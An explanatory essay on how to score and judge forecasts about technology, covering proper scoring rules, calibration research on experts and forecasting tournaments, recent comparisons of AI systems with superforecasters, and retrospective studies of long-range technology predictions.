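Technology forecasts are often about dates and quantities, such as the year of the first fusion power plant or the price of a solar panel in 2035. If a person gives 80% ranges for many such questions, about eight in ten of the ranges should contain the answer. The share that do is called the *coverage*. About half of the remaining answers should fall below the range and half above it. If nearly all of them are technologies that arrived later than the range allowed, the person is too optimistic about dates as well as too sure.

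Good coverage isn't enough, because a person who knows nothing could reach 80% by giving eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes an *interval score* that also accounts for width. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside the range, and lower is better. Suppose one person's 80% range for fusion electricity is 2030 to 2045 and another's is 2028 to 2058. If it arrives in 2040, the narrower range scores 15 and the wider one 30. If it arrives in 2048, the narrower range misses by three years and its score rises to 45, which is worse than the wider range's 30.

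Gneiting and Raftery tested three methods of making 95% ranges on 100,000 simulated cases. With each method, the ranges contained the outcome almost exactly 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average had a worse interval score than the standard method, because its ranges shrank to a single point in the cases where the outcome was most uncertain.

If a forecaster gives a full set of probabilities for different dates, the assessor can use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). This amounts to asking, for every possible date, "Will it have happened by then?", and adding up the Brier scores. Suppose someone forecasts the first year in which a fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, and the event happens in 2029:

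| By the end of | Stated probability | Had it happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 2030 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2031 | 100% | Yes | 0.00 |

The total is 0.30 years. If a forecaster names a single year with complete certainty, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a forecast of "2031" would score 2. This lets an assessor compare people who give probabilities with people who give only a date.

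The CRPS also lets an assessor start scoring a forecast before the technology arrives. Suppose someone gave date ranges for ten technologies and three have arrived. Those three are bound to be among the earlier ones, so checking only those makes the person look too pessimistic about dates. The assessor can instead add up the rows known so far for all ten technologies and compare the total with another forecaster's for the same rows. In the table, for example, the first two rows are known by the end of 2028, whether or not the plant ever opens.

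### How little a short record proves

Someone who gets only seven out of ten forecasts right at 90% confidence may be unlucky rather than overconfident. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten forecasts at 90%, the chance that all ten come true is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance of exactly nine is 39%, and the chance of exactly eight is 19%. That leaves about 7% for seven or fewer, so about seven in a hundred perfectly calibrated people would have a record this bad or worse. Luck can also hide overconfidence. If someone's "90%" forecasts each have an 80% chance of coming true, they still have a 38% chance of getting nine or ten out of ten.

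An assessor needs about 130 independent forecasts to tell the calibrated person, who is right 90% of the time, from the overconfident one, who is right 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of misjudging each. Over *n* forecasts, the share that comes true varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.3/√*n* for the calibrated person and 0.4/√*n* for the overconfident one. The required *n* is the one at which 1.645 × (0.3 + 0.4)/√*n* equals the gap of 0.1 between their success rates. The pass mark would be about 86% correct. With 50 forecasts, the assessor would misjudge about one person in six, and with ten, about one in three. Both the required number of forecasts and these error rates rise if the forecasts tend to come true or fail together.

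Few people have published 130 forecasts at 90%. Severe overconfidence can be detected with far fewer, because about 20 forecasts are enough to distinguish a forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time from one whose 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time, with the same error rates. Claims of near-certainty are the hardest to check. A forum post, *Use Normal Predictions*, observes that testing someone's 99% forecasts takes hundreds of them, unless many turn out wrong, and suggests asking instead for forecasts of a quantity with a stated spread. Each of these gives some evidence about calibration, because the outcome can fall near the middle of the forecast or far out in its tail.

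It also takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events that each have a true chance of 50%. One forecaster knows this and always scores 0.25. Another says 60% every time and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. Being ten points off therefore worsens the average score by only 0.01, while luck moves the score on each question by 0.10. The less accurate forecaster still gets the better score about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation with a wider mix of probabilities, scored logarithmically. In about 24% of 50-question tournaments, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat one who knew every true probability.

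The mathematics department at the University of York runs a prediction tournament for the football World Cup. MacKay won the 2010 contest, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002 over the head of department, who had been copying the bookmakers' odds. A winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be fairly sure of being the best forecaster, so MacKay attributes the win to luck.

Winning a forecasting tournament can be a sign of bad habits. When only first place counts, someone in third place near the end has a reason to turn a 55% belief into a 100% forecast, because the exaggeration may improve their chance of winning. This incentive can exist even when the scoring rule for each forecast is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. An assessor who hears that a forecaster won a tournament should ask for the average score and the number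 of questions.

### What to compare a score with

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the United States had been correct. His count included correct forecasts of "no tornado". If tornadoes struck in, say, 2% of cases, a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right 98% of the time.

Sceptics about technology can build an impressive record in the same way. Suppose that people name 100 possible breakthroughs for the coming year, and two of them happen. A sceptic who gave each one a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0197, which looks excellent. But the sceptic's forecasts have no resolution, because they are all the same, and giving each breakthrough 2% would have scored slightly better. A forecaster who gave 40% to the two breakthroughs that happened and 5% to the other 98 would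 do better still, scoring 0.0097, about half the sceptic's score, despite being too high on nearly every question.

A forecaster should therefore at least beat a prediction that nothing will change, but that benchmark is too easy for anything that changes steadily. Siegert warns that the average past frequency is often a poor benchmark when there is a trend, and gives an example from forecasts of European summer temperatures between 1983 and 2009. The forecasts had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees. A benchmark based on the average of all the summers scored 0.22, but one based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, which roughly halved the forecasts' apparent advantage. Computing costs and AI test scores have often followed trends for years at a time, so somebody who predicted continued improvement deserves credit only if the prediction was more accurate than extending the earlier trend.

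A tougher comparison is with other people's forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the crowd's median at the time of the forecast. The timing matters because a 70% forecast that was bold in January may be stale by June. Metaculus finds that its crowd forecast beats most of the individuals in it, so an individual who does as well as the crowd is doing well, but may just be copying it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 on Metaculus within a few months by entering the crowd's median on every question. Metaculus has since replaced the points system that made this possible, and it now hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

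Meteorologists often express the comparison as a *skill score*, which is one minus the forecaster's score divided by the benchmark's. The person with ten forecasts at 90% and ten at 60% has a skill score of −8% compared with saying 65% every time, and +2% compared with saying 50%. A claim of skill means little without a named benchmark. Gneiting and Raftery also caution that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A Brier score of 0.15 would be good when half the events happen but poor when one in ten does, since saying 10% every time would then score 0.09.

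### How a record can mislead

Forecasters usually choose which questions to answer, so they can improve their average Brier score by choosing easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average of *p*(1 − *p*) should avoid every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. Someone with an average of 0.09 should therefore skip every question between 10% and 90%. A perfect forecast of 30%, for example, has an expected score of 0.21, which would worsen their average. Decision-makers often need the most help with questions in that range.

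When many people have answered the same questions, an assessor can correct fairly well for how easy each question was. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this by subtracting the average score on each question from the forecaster's own score and dividing by the spread of scores. This isn't possible for a lone commentator who invents their own questions, but the assessor can instead choose a set of questions on which informed people disagree and ask the commentator to answer all of them.

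Missing forecasts distort a track record more than easy ones do. If someone makes 100 predictions, 60 come true, and they delete half of the 40 failures, their apparent accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. The same distortion can happen without dishonesty, because audiences remember hits. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one will get all ten right, and that person will get the attention. If one famous success made a forecaster known, an assessor should therefore judge them on their other forecasts. To find these, the assessor needs dated lists or archived copies that the forecaster could not have edited later.

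Scoring forecasts also requires deciding what counts as a hit. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them publicly a year later. It never edits the original wording and gives a reason for each verdict, which is much better than most commentators manage. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. The 2025 predictions alone had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so their success rate is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial hit earns no credit, half credit or full credit.

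The authors advise readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion. It would be better to have an outside grader who doesn't know who made each prediction. But without a probability for each prediction, no grader could tell from these totals whether the authors were overconfident.

Late updates can also make a forecaster look more accurate than they were. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for eleven months, then moves to 98% in the last month, when the outcome is nearly obvious, and the event happens. The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.0004, but the average over the year is 0.23. Metaculus averages scores over time to encourage forecasters to update, which also stops a late change from hiding a poor start. An assessor without a full forecast history can pick a date in advance and score the forecast that stood on that day.

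Even time-averaging can distort scores on questions of the form "Will it happen before 2030?", because only a "yes" can settle the question before the deadline. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of this year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance at the end of next year. The true chance of "yes" is 36%. If the site averages a forecaster's Brier scores only over the time the question is open, this year's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens this year, but only half if the question stays open through next year. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by saying 47% this year instead of 36%. Metaculus avoids this by including the time between an early "yes" and the planned closing date in the average, scored as zero. A site without some such correction gives an unearned advantage to people who predict that events will happen soon.

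## How well calibrated people are

Few people who make confident claims about technology have 130 scored forecasts to check. An assessor who can't check a person's record can still look at how well calibrated similar people have been. Calibration varies a great deal between groups. American weather forecasters' probabilities come close to matching how often the predicted weather occurs. When American chief financial officers gave ranges for the stock market that they were supposed to be 80% sure of, the result fell within the range 36% of the time.

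### What quizzes found

In a common experiment, people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviews such studies up to 1980. The summary of an earlier version, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), concludes that people overestimate how much they know in most tasks, and more so as the task gets harder. When people get more than about three quarters of the answers right, they tend to be underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the *hard–easy effect*.

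Part of the effect comes from the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who knows nothing and gets half the answers right can only be overconfident, while someone who gets everything right can only be underconfident. But people also seem to adjust their confidence too little when the difficulty changes. Suppose a person is 75% sure on average in a hard quiz and gets 60% right, then is 85% sure in an easy one and gets 90% right. They are 15 points overconfident in the hard quiz and 5 points underconfident in the easy one.

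People do worse when they estimate quantities. In the studies reviewed, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%.

These are averages, and most of the studies pooled many people's answers, but Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that calibration is essentially a property of individuals. In a training experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), about a third of participants seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. The averages are therefore a starting point for judging a stranger, until there is a record to use instead.

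Forecasting the year a technology will arrive means answering a hard question by estimating a quantity, and people were most overconfident under those conditions. However, quizzes are artificial, and researchers can make the questions as tricky as they like, so studies of real forecasts are better evidence.

### Three things called overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*. *Overestimation* is overrating one's own past or future performance. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking that one is better than other people. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's estimates are right, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow.

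The same person can be overconfident in one sense and underconfident in another. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. Their explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose people expect to get five questions right out of ten, but the quiz is very hard and everybody gets two. Each person notices that it is going badly and guesses that they got three. Knowing less about the others, they guess that the others got four, so they overestimate their own score while placing themselves below average. Overprecision, which is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, was more persistent than the other two errors.

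Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision can all affect a technology forecast. The head of a fusion company who promises a working plant by 2030 may be overestimating their own team, and a commentator who dismisses every other forecaster may be showing overplacement. But overprecision matters most for the claim "it will arrive by year X", because it affects even people with no project of their own and distorts forecasts of "soon" and "not soon" in the same way.

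Suppose an optimist's 80% range for the first fusion power plant is 2045 to 2055, and a sceptic's is 2055 to 2075. If their uncertainty is bell-shaped, the optimist gives fusion a 90% chance by 2055 and the sceptic gives it 10%. If both ranges were three times as wide with the same centres, the optimist's probability would fall to 67% and the sceptic's would rise to 33%. They would still disagree about the most likely date, but most of the gap between their original probabilities came from their narrow ranges.

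The factor of three comes from finance chiefs, whose ranges needed to be roughly three times as wide to be well calibrated. Nobody has measured the equivalent factor for technology forecasters.

### Weather forecasters and finance chiefs

The United States National Weather Service has put probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler ran experiments in which the Service's forecasters gave ranges for the next maximum or minimum temperature, with a stated probability that the temperature would fall inside. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they concluded that forecasters could make both kinds of forecast reliably, so weather forecasters largely avoid even the bias towards narrow ranges.

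*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the service's rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated and unbiased but somewhat lacking in resolution, the ability to separate wet days from dry ones.

Finance chiefs were much worse calibrated. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011 that asked American executives, most of them chief financial officers, to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500. Each gave a best guess, a low figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Across 13,346 forecasts, the return landed between the low and high figures 36.3% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

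That number may partly reflect bad luck, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so the 13,346 forecasts cover only about ten years of market history, including the crash of 2008. But bad luck can't explain most of the result. Even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of the returns fell inside the executives' ranges. Nearly all the executives would have done better by using the historical spread of returns. The middle 80% of past annual returns spanned 42.2 percentage points, but the executives' average range was 14.5 points wide, and only 3.4% of them gave a range wider than the historical one.

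When markets were turbulent, the executives lowered the bottom of their forecast ranges, but not by enough, and the outcome fell outside those ranges most often when a warning would have been most useful. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest and borrow more, though Ben-David and colleagues can't say that the overconfidence caused this.

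### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Technology forecasts have more in common with political forecasts than with forecasts of rain. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

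Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain or nearly certain did not happen. The experts forecast more accurately than students but less accurately than simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue.

Some experts forecast better than others, and the difference lay more in how they reasoned than in what they believed. Tetlock used an old distinction between *hedgehogs*, who explain most events with one big idea, and *foxes*, who combine many smaller ideas and more readily admit exceptions. Foxes were better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, perhaps because knowing a subject well makes it easier to find support for their big idea. A technology hedgehog might believe that computing trends always continue, or that every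 wave of hype ends in disappointment.

The experts whom journalists consulted most were also more overconfident than their less well-known colleagues. This could be because editors prefer people with bold, simple stories, or because fame makes people bolder. Research in finance offers some evidence for each explanation. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and so end up either at the top or fired, while cautious ones stay in the middle. They also cite a study by Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, who found that stock market forecasters grew more overconfident after successful forecasts. An assessor should therefore not take a prominent position as evidence of calibration, even if the person reached it by being right.

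A later tournament gave a more encouraging result. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency paid several teams to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that over three years the volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, mostly because they were overconfident in the forecasts they were surest of. The gap was about 1 point among those who had received training and worked in teams. As an event drew nearer, the volunteers' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

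The project also put its best performers, roughly the top 2%, into elite teams each year and called them *superforecasters*. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* that these forecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of new questions. If their earlier success had been luck, most would have fallen back towards the average the following year.

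Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, while many of Tetlock's concerned events much further off. The volunteers also knew from the start that someone would score them against each other. Because of these differences, the results don't show that ordinary volunteers are far better calibrated than Tetlock's experts.

### What the well-calibrated groups have in common

Weather forecasters and tournament volunteers answer many similar questions, learn the results fairly soon, and receive scores. These three conditions probably help produce good calibration, but no experiment has tested this by randomly assigning people to become weather forecasters. The review by Lichtenstein and colleagues leaves open whether weather forecasters give good temperature ranges because of their training, their experience, the instructions they received, or something about temperature itself.

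The finance chiefs had some of these conditions. They could follow the share index every day, and they answered the same survey question every quarter. But nobody compared their old ranges with the results and showed them how often they had missed. This suggests that repetition and available feedback aren't enough without that comparison. Other professions fit the same pattern, as Ben-David and colleagues list studies that found clinical psychologists, physicians and nurses too sure of their judgements, though they all see one case after another.

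People who forecast transformative technology usually get little feedback on their forecasts. The event they predict happens only once, the answer may be decades away, and hardly anyone goes back to check. Someone who spends a career thinking about AGI or fusion may learn a great deal about the subject without getting any practice in distinguishing beliefs that deserve 70% confidence from those that deserve 95%.

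Some technology forecasters also answer short-term questions on a scored platform. Good calibration on those questions is evidence that their technology forecasts are well calibrated too, but the skill may not carry over fully. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to be better calibrated, the trainees improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

### What happens over longer horizons

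Most of the evidence on calibration comes from questions that resolve within about a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy in the earlier political study fell towards chance about five years out.

The best evidence on longer periods is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen. In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. All of these periods had ended by 2022. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly and rarely, which they thought would give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

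Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but specialists on borders had no such advantage. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts got longer on the subjects where expertise had not helped with shorter forecasts. So some people can say something useful about events 25 years away, and an expert's performance over five years gives some indication of how they will do over 25.

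The nuclear result is a fairer test of skill than a simple count of correct forecasts, which would reward anyone who always predicted no change, as with Finley's tornadoes. Proliferation specialists had to identify the few countries that were more likely to change, and they did so better than well-informed colleagues. But the study is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI's arrival. In 1988 a specialist could see which governments had reactors, enemies and a secret programme, and several countries had already built the bomb, whereas nobody has built AGI, so its forecasters have no earlier cases to study.

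Forecasters seem to know that the distant future is uncertain. The finance chiefs also forecast average annual returns over ten years. Their ranges were still too narrow, but less so than their one-year ranges. They gave wider ranges when they disagreed more with each other about long-run returns.

Events that happen early distort calibration checks on long-dated questions, just as they distort checks on date ranges. Suppose a platform asks 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 2040?", forecasters correctly give each a 50% chance, and ten of the events have happened by 2026. No question can resolve as "no" before 2040, so anyone who checks only the resolved questions in 2026 will find that events given a 50% chance happened every time.

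*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures the effect in 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 Metaculus events. Only 35 of these events had happened before a closing date that was still in the future. Including them raised the apparent frequency of "yes" at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, about half the overconfidence that Moore and colleagues measured in the Good Judgment Project. The bias makes people who predict that events will happen soon look more accurate than they are, because their successes can be counted years before their failures.

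### Are confident people more accurate?

A person's stated confidence is more useful for comparing their forecasts with each other than with someone else's, because most people have some sense of which of their own beliefs are shakier. Brier's early rain forecaster expected rain too often, but it still rained far more often after high forecasts than after low ones. Similarly, if an acquaintance is surer about fusion than about AGI, that is some evidence that their fusion forecast is more likely to be right.

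Comparing confidence between people is much less informative. One person's 90% may come true as often as another's 70%, and in Tetlock's study the forecasters who reasoned most boldly had the worse record. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, but those forecasters had all answered the same questions under the same scoring rule. Two people arguing about AGI haven't been tested that way, so we can't infer that the more certain one is more likely to be right.

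Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed people the forecasts of two imaginary financial analysts, one moderate and one more extreme. People tended to prefer the extreme analyst and think them more knowledgeable, even when the moderate one was better calibrated. On this evidence, commentators have a reason to sound more confident than they are.

Later work makes listeners look more sensible. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses in an imaginary trial. At first, they found the more confident witness more believable. But when both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, people trusted the one who had been unsure of that detail more than the one who had been sure of everything.

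Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran eleven studies with about 4,800 people for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a probability or a range. When they had to choose between advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Advisers can apparently say "there's a 70% chance" in a confident tone without being rated lower.

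The trial experiment also shows why this does little to protect against overconfident technology forecasts. People lowered their trust only after they learned of an error. A listener who hears that AGI is certain by 2040, or certain not to come by then, will have to wait a long time to learn whether the forecast was wrong.

### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions that tournaments ask. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, withdrew that view in August. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives speed as their main advantage, since a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.)

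Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of these systems, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

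In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. Superforecasters worked largely alone in that round and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment says they normally do better by working in teams and revising. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment also complains that too many questions reward looking things up, and suspects that the systems copy market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

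Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, examined the copying in *The Copier Line* and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models, when they weren't given the price, scored little better than a forecaster who always says 50%. So most AI entries owed nearly all their skill on those questions to the market price. But the superforecasters had been shown a price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

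Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing skill beyond the market price. Cassi's system improved on the market's Brier score by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017. Neither improvement would remain statistically significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested, and the superforecasters' figure rests on only 57 resolved questions. The copying objection is therefore right about AI forecasters in general but weak against the best one.

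Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by inviting ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to compete in each season of a series now named FutureEval. It combines their forecasts and compares them with those of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The 2026 figures come from Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on the spring season, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December:

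| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A score of zero is a tie, −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer gap is so small that luck could easily have decided which group scored higher. As individuals, the Pros still had an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

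People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems came first and second in the summer, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). With about fifty questions in each contest, neither ranking is much evidence of whether people or AI systems forecast better, for the reasons MacKay gave about the World Cup.

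Good Judgment's favourite counterexample has the same weakness. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100%. The market was in the low 90s, and an AI system tested by the Financial Times was below 90% before it rose into line with the other forecasts. The Fed did cut rates, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, and one wrong forecast at 100% would worsen it by far more.

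A more serious limit is the kind of question tested. FutureEval's questions resolve within months. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the ForecastBench questions resolved so far tend to cover short periods and have plentiful data, and the longer-range ones are still pending. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers now need to learn how fast this success fades on other kinds, such as what would follow if some event happened.

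An AI system's date for the first fusion plant therefore has no better track record than a person's, but its estimates for the coming year do have a track record. If an assessor, an acquaintance and a sceptic have agreed on near-term signs, such as how many of 100 jobs an AI system will pass by next December, the assessor can put the same questions to a good AI forecaster and get a cheap third opinion to score alongside theirs.

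## The record of long-range technology forecasts

To judge forecasts that look further ahead than a tournament does, an assessor has to check how technology forecasts published decades ago turned out. Several researchers have done this, and the success rates they found range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they graded the forecasts.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

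Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from science and industry rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% passed, with an average rating of 2 or better. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

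Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for individual items, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, roughly inferred their confidence from other remarks. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also said they would take even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, on a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so their probability for each item on the main list should have been above 83%.

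If the forecasters gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Even untrained people do better on fairly hard quiz questions, where they are right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, according to the research that Muehlhauser cites.

Holding Kahn and Wiener to 90% may be unfair, because they also wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks they meant the number anyway, and their list of "less likely" innovations is good evidence that they did.

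### What counts as coming true

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report the highest success rate. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. A technology passed if anyone in the world had a tested system, had put one on sale or was using one experimentally. It did not have to be common, and the graders did not mark a forecast down if the technology arrived early. They could also give partial credit, and the average grade was 0.76.

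*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used a much stricter rule. The event could come early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, under this rule, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time and longer ones only 14% of the time.

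Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger study of forecasts at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and determined the outcomes of 435. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of the 435 succeeded.

| Study | Forecasts | Rule for success | Success rate |
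|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967, for 2000 | Judges' average rating of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s, for 2020 | A working system exists anywhere; partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on all subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
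| Mullins, technology only | 128 of the 435 | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |

Mullins found a much higher success rate than Fye and colleagues, but grading can't explain the difference because both used the 30% rule. Mullins also found no decline in success for longer-range forecasts. The rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those more than 20 years ahead.

The rule gives a ten-year forecast a seven-year window to be right and a 30-year forecast a 19-year window, so similar success rates don't show that people can forecast 30 years ahead as well as ten. Mullins calculated that if the event were equally likely in any of 59 years, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast, 22% for a 20-year forecast and 32% for a 30-year forecast. The ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as random guesses would, but the longest ones did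 hardly better than guessing.

The benchmark is weak because it assumes that every event will eventually happen, and a guesser would do worse if some never did. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds it unconvincing. But the widening window makes the fall in accuracy that Fye and colleagues measured more striking, because the long forecasts did worse despite having more room for error.

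Mullins overstates the results in concluding that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess. Forecasts made by asking experts succeeded 17% of the time in the final analysis, while random guesses succeeded 21% of the time on average. The statistical test could not show that the expert forecasts were worse than guessing, but Mullins's conclusion requires evidence that they were better.

Mullins also found, as Fye and colleagues had, that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early. However, Mullins could measure an error in years only for events that had happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis. The other 187 had no date to compare, and some of them concerned figures such as population, which may never reach the stated level. If we count events that still haven't happened as late, these forecasters named a date too early much more often than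 too late.

### When following a trend works

The best-supported result in these studies is that people forecast information technology more accurately than other kinds of technology. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than about half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest.

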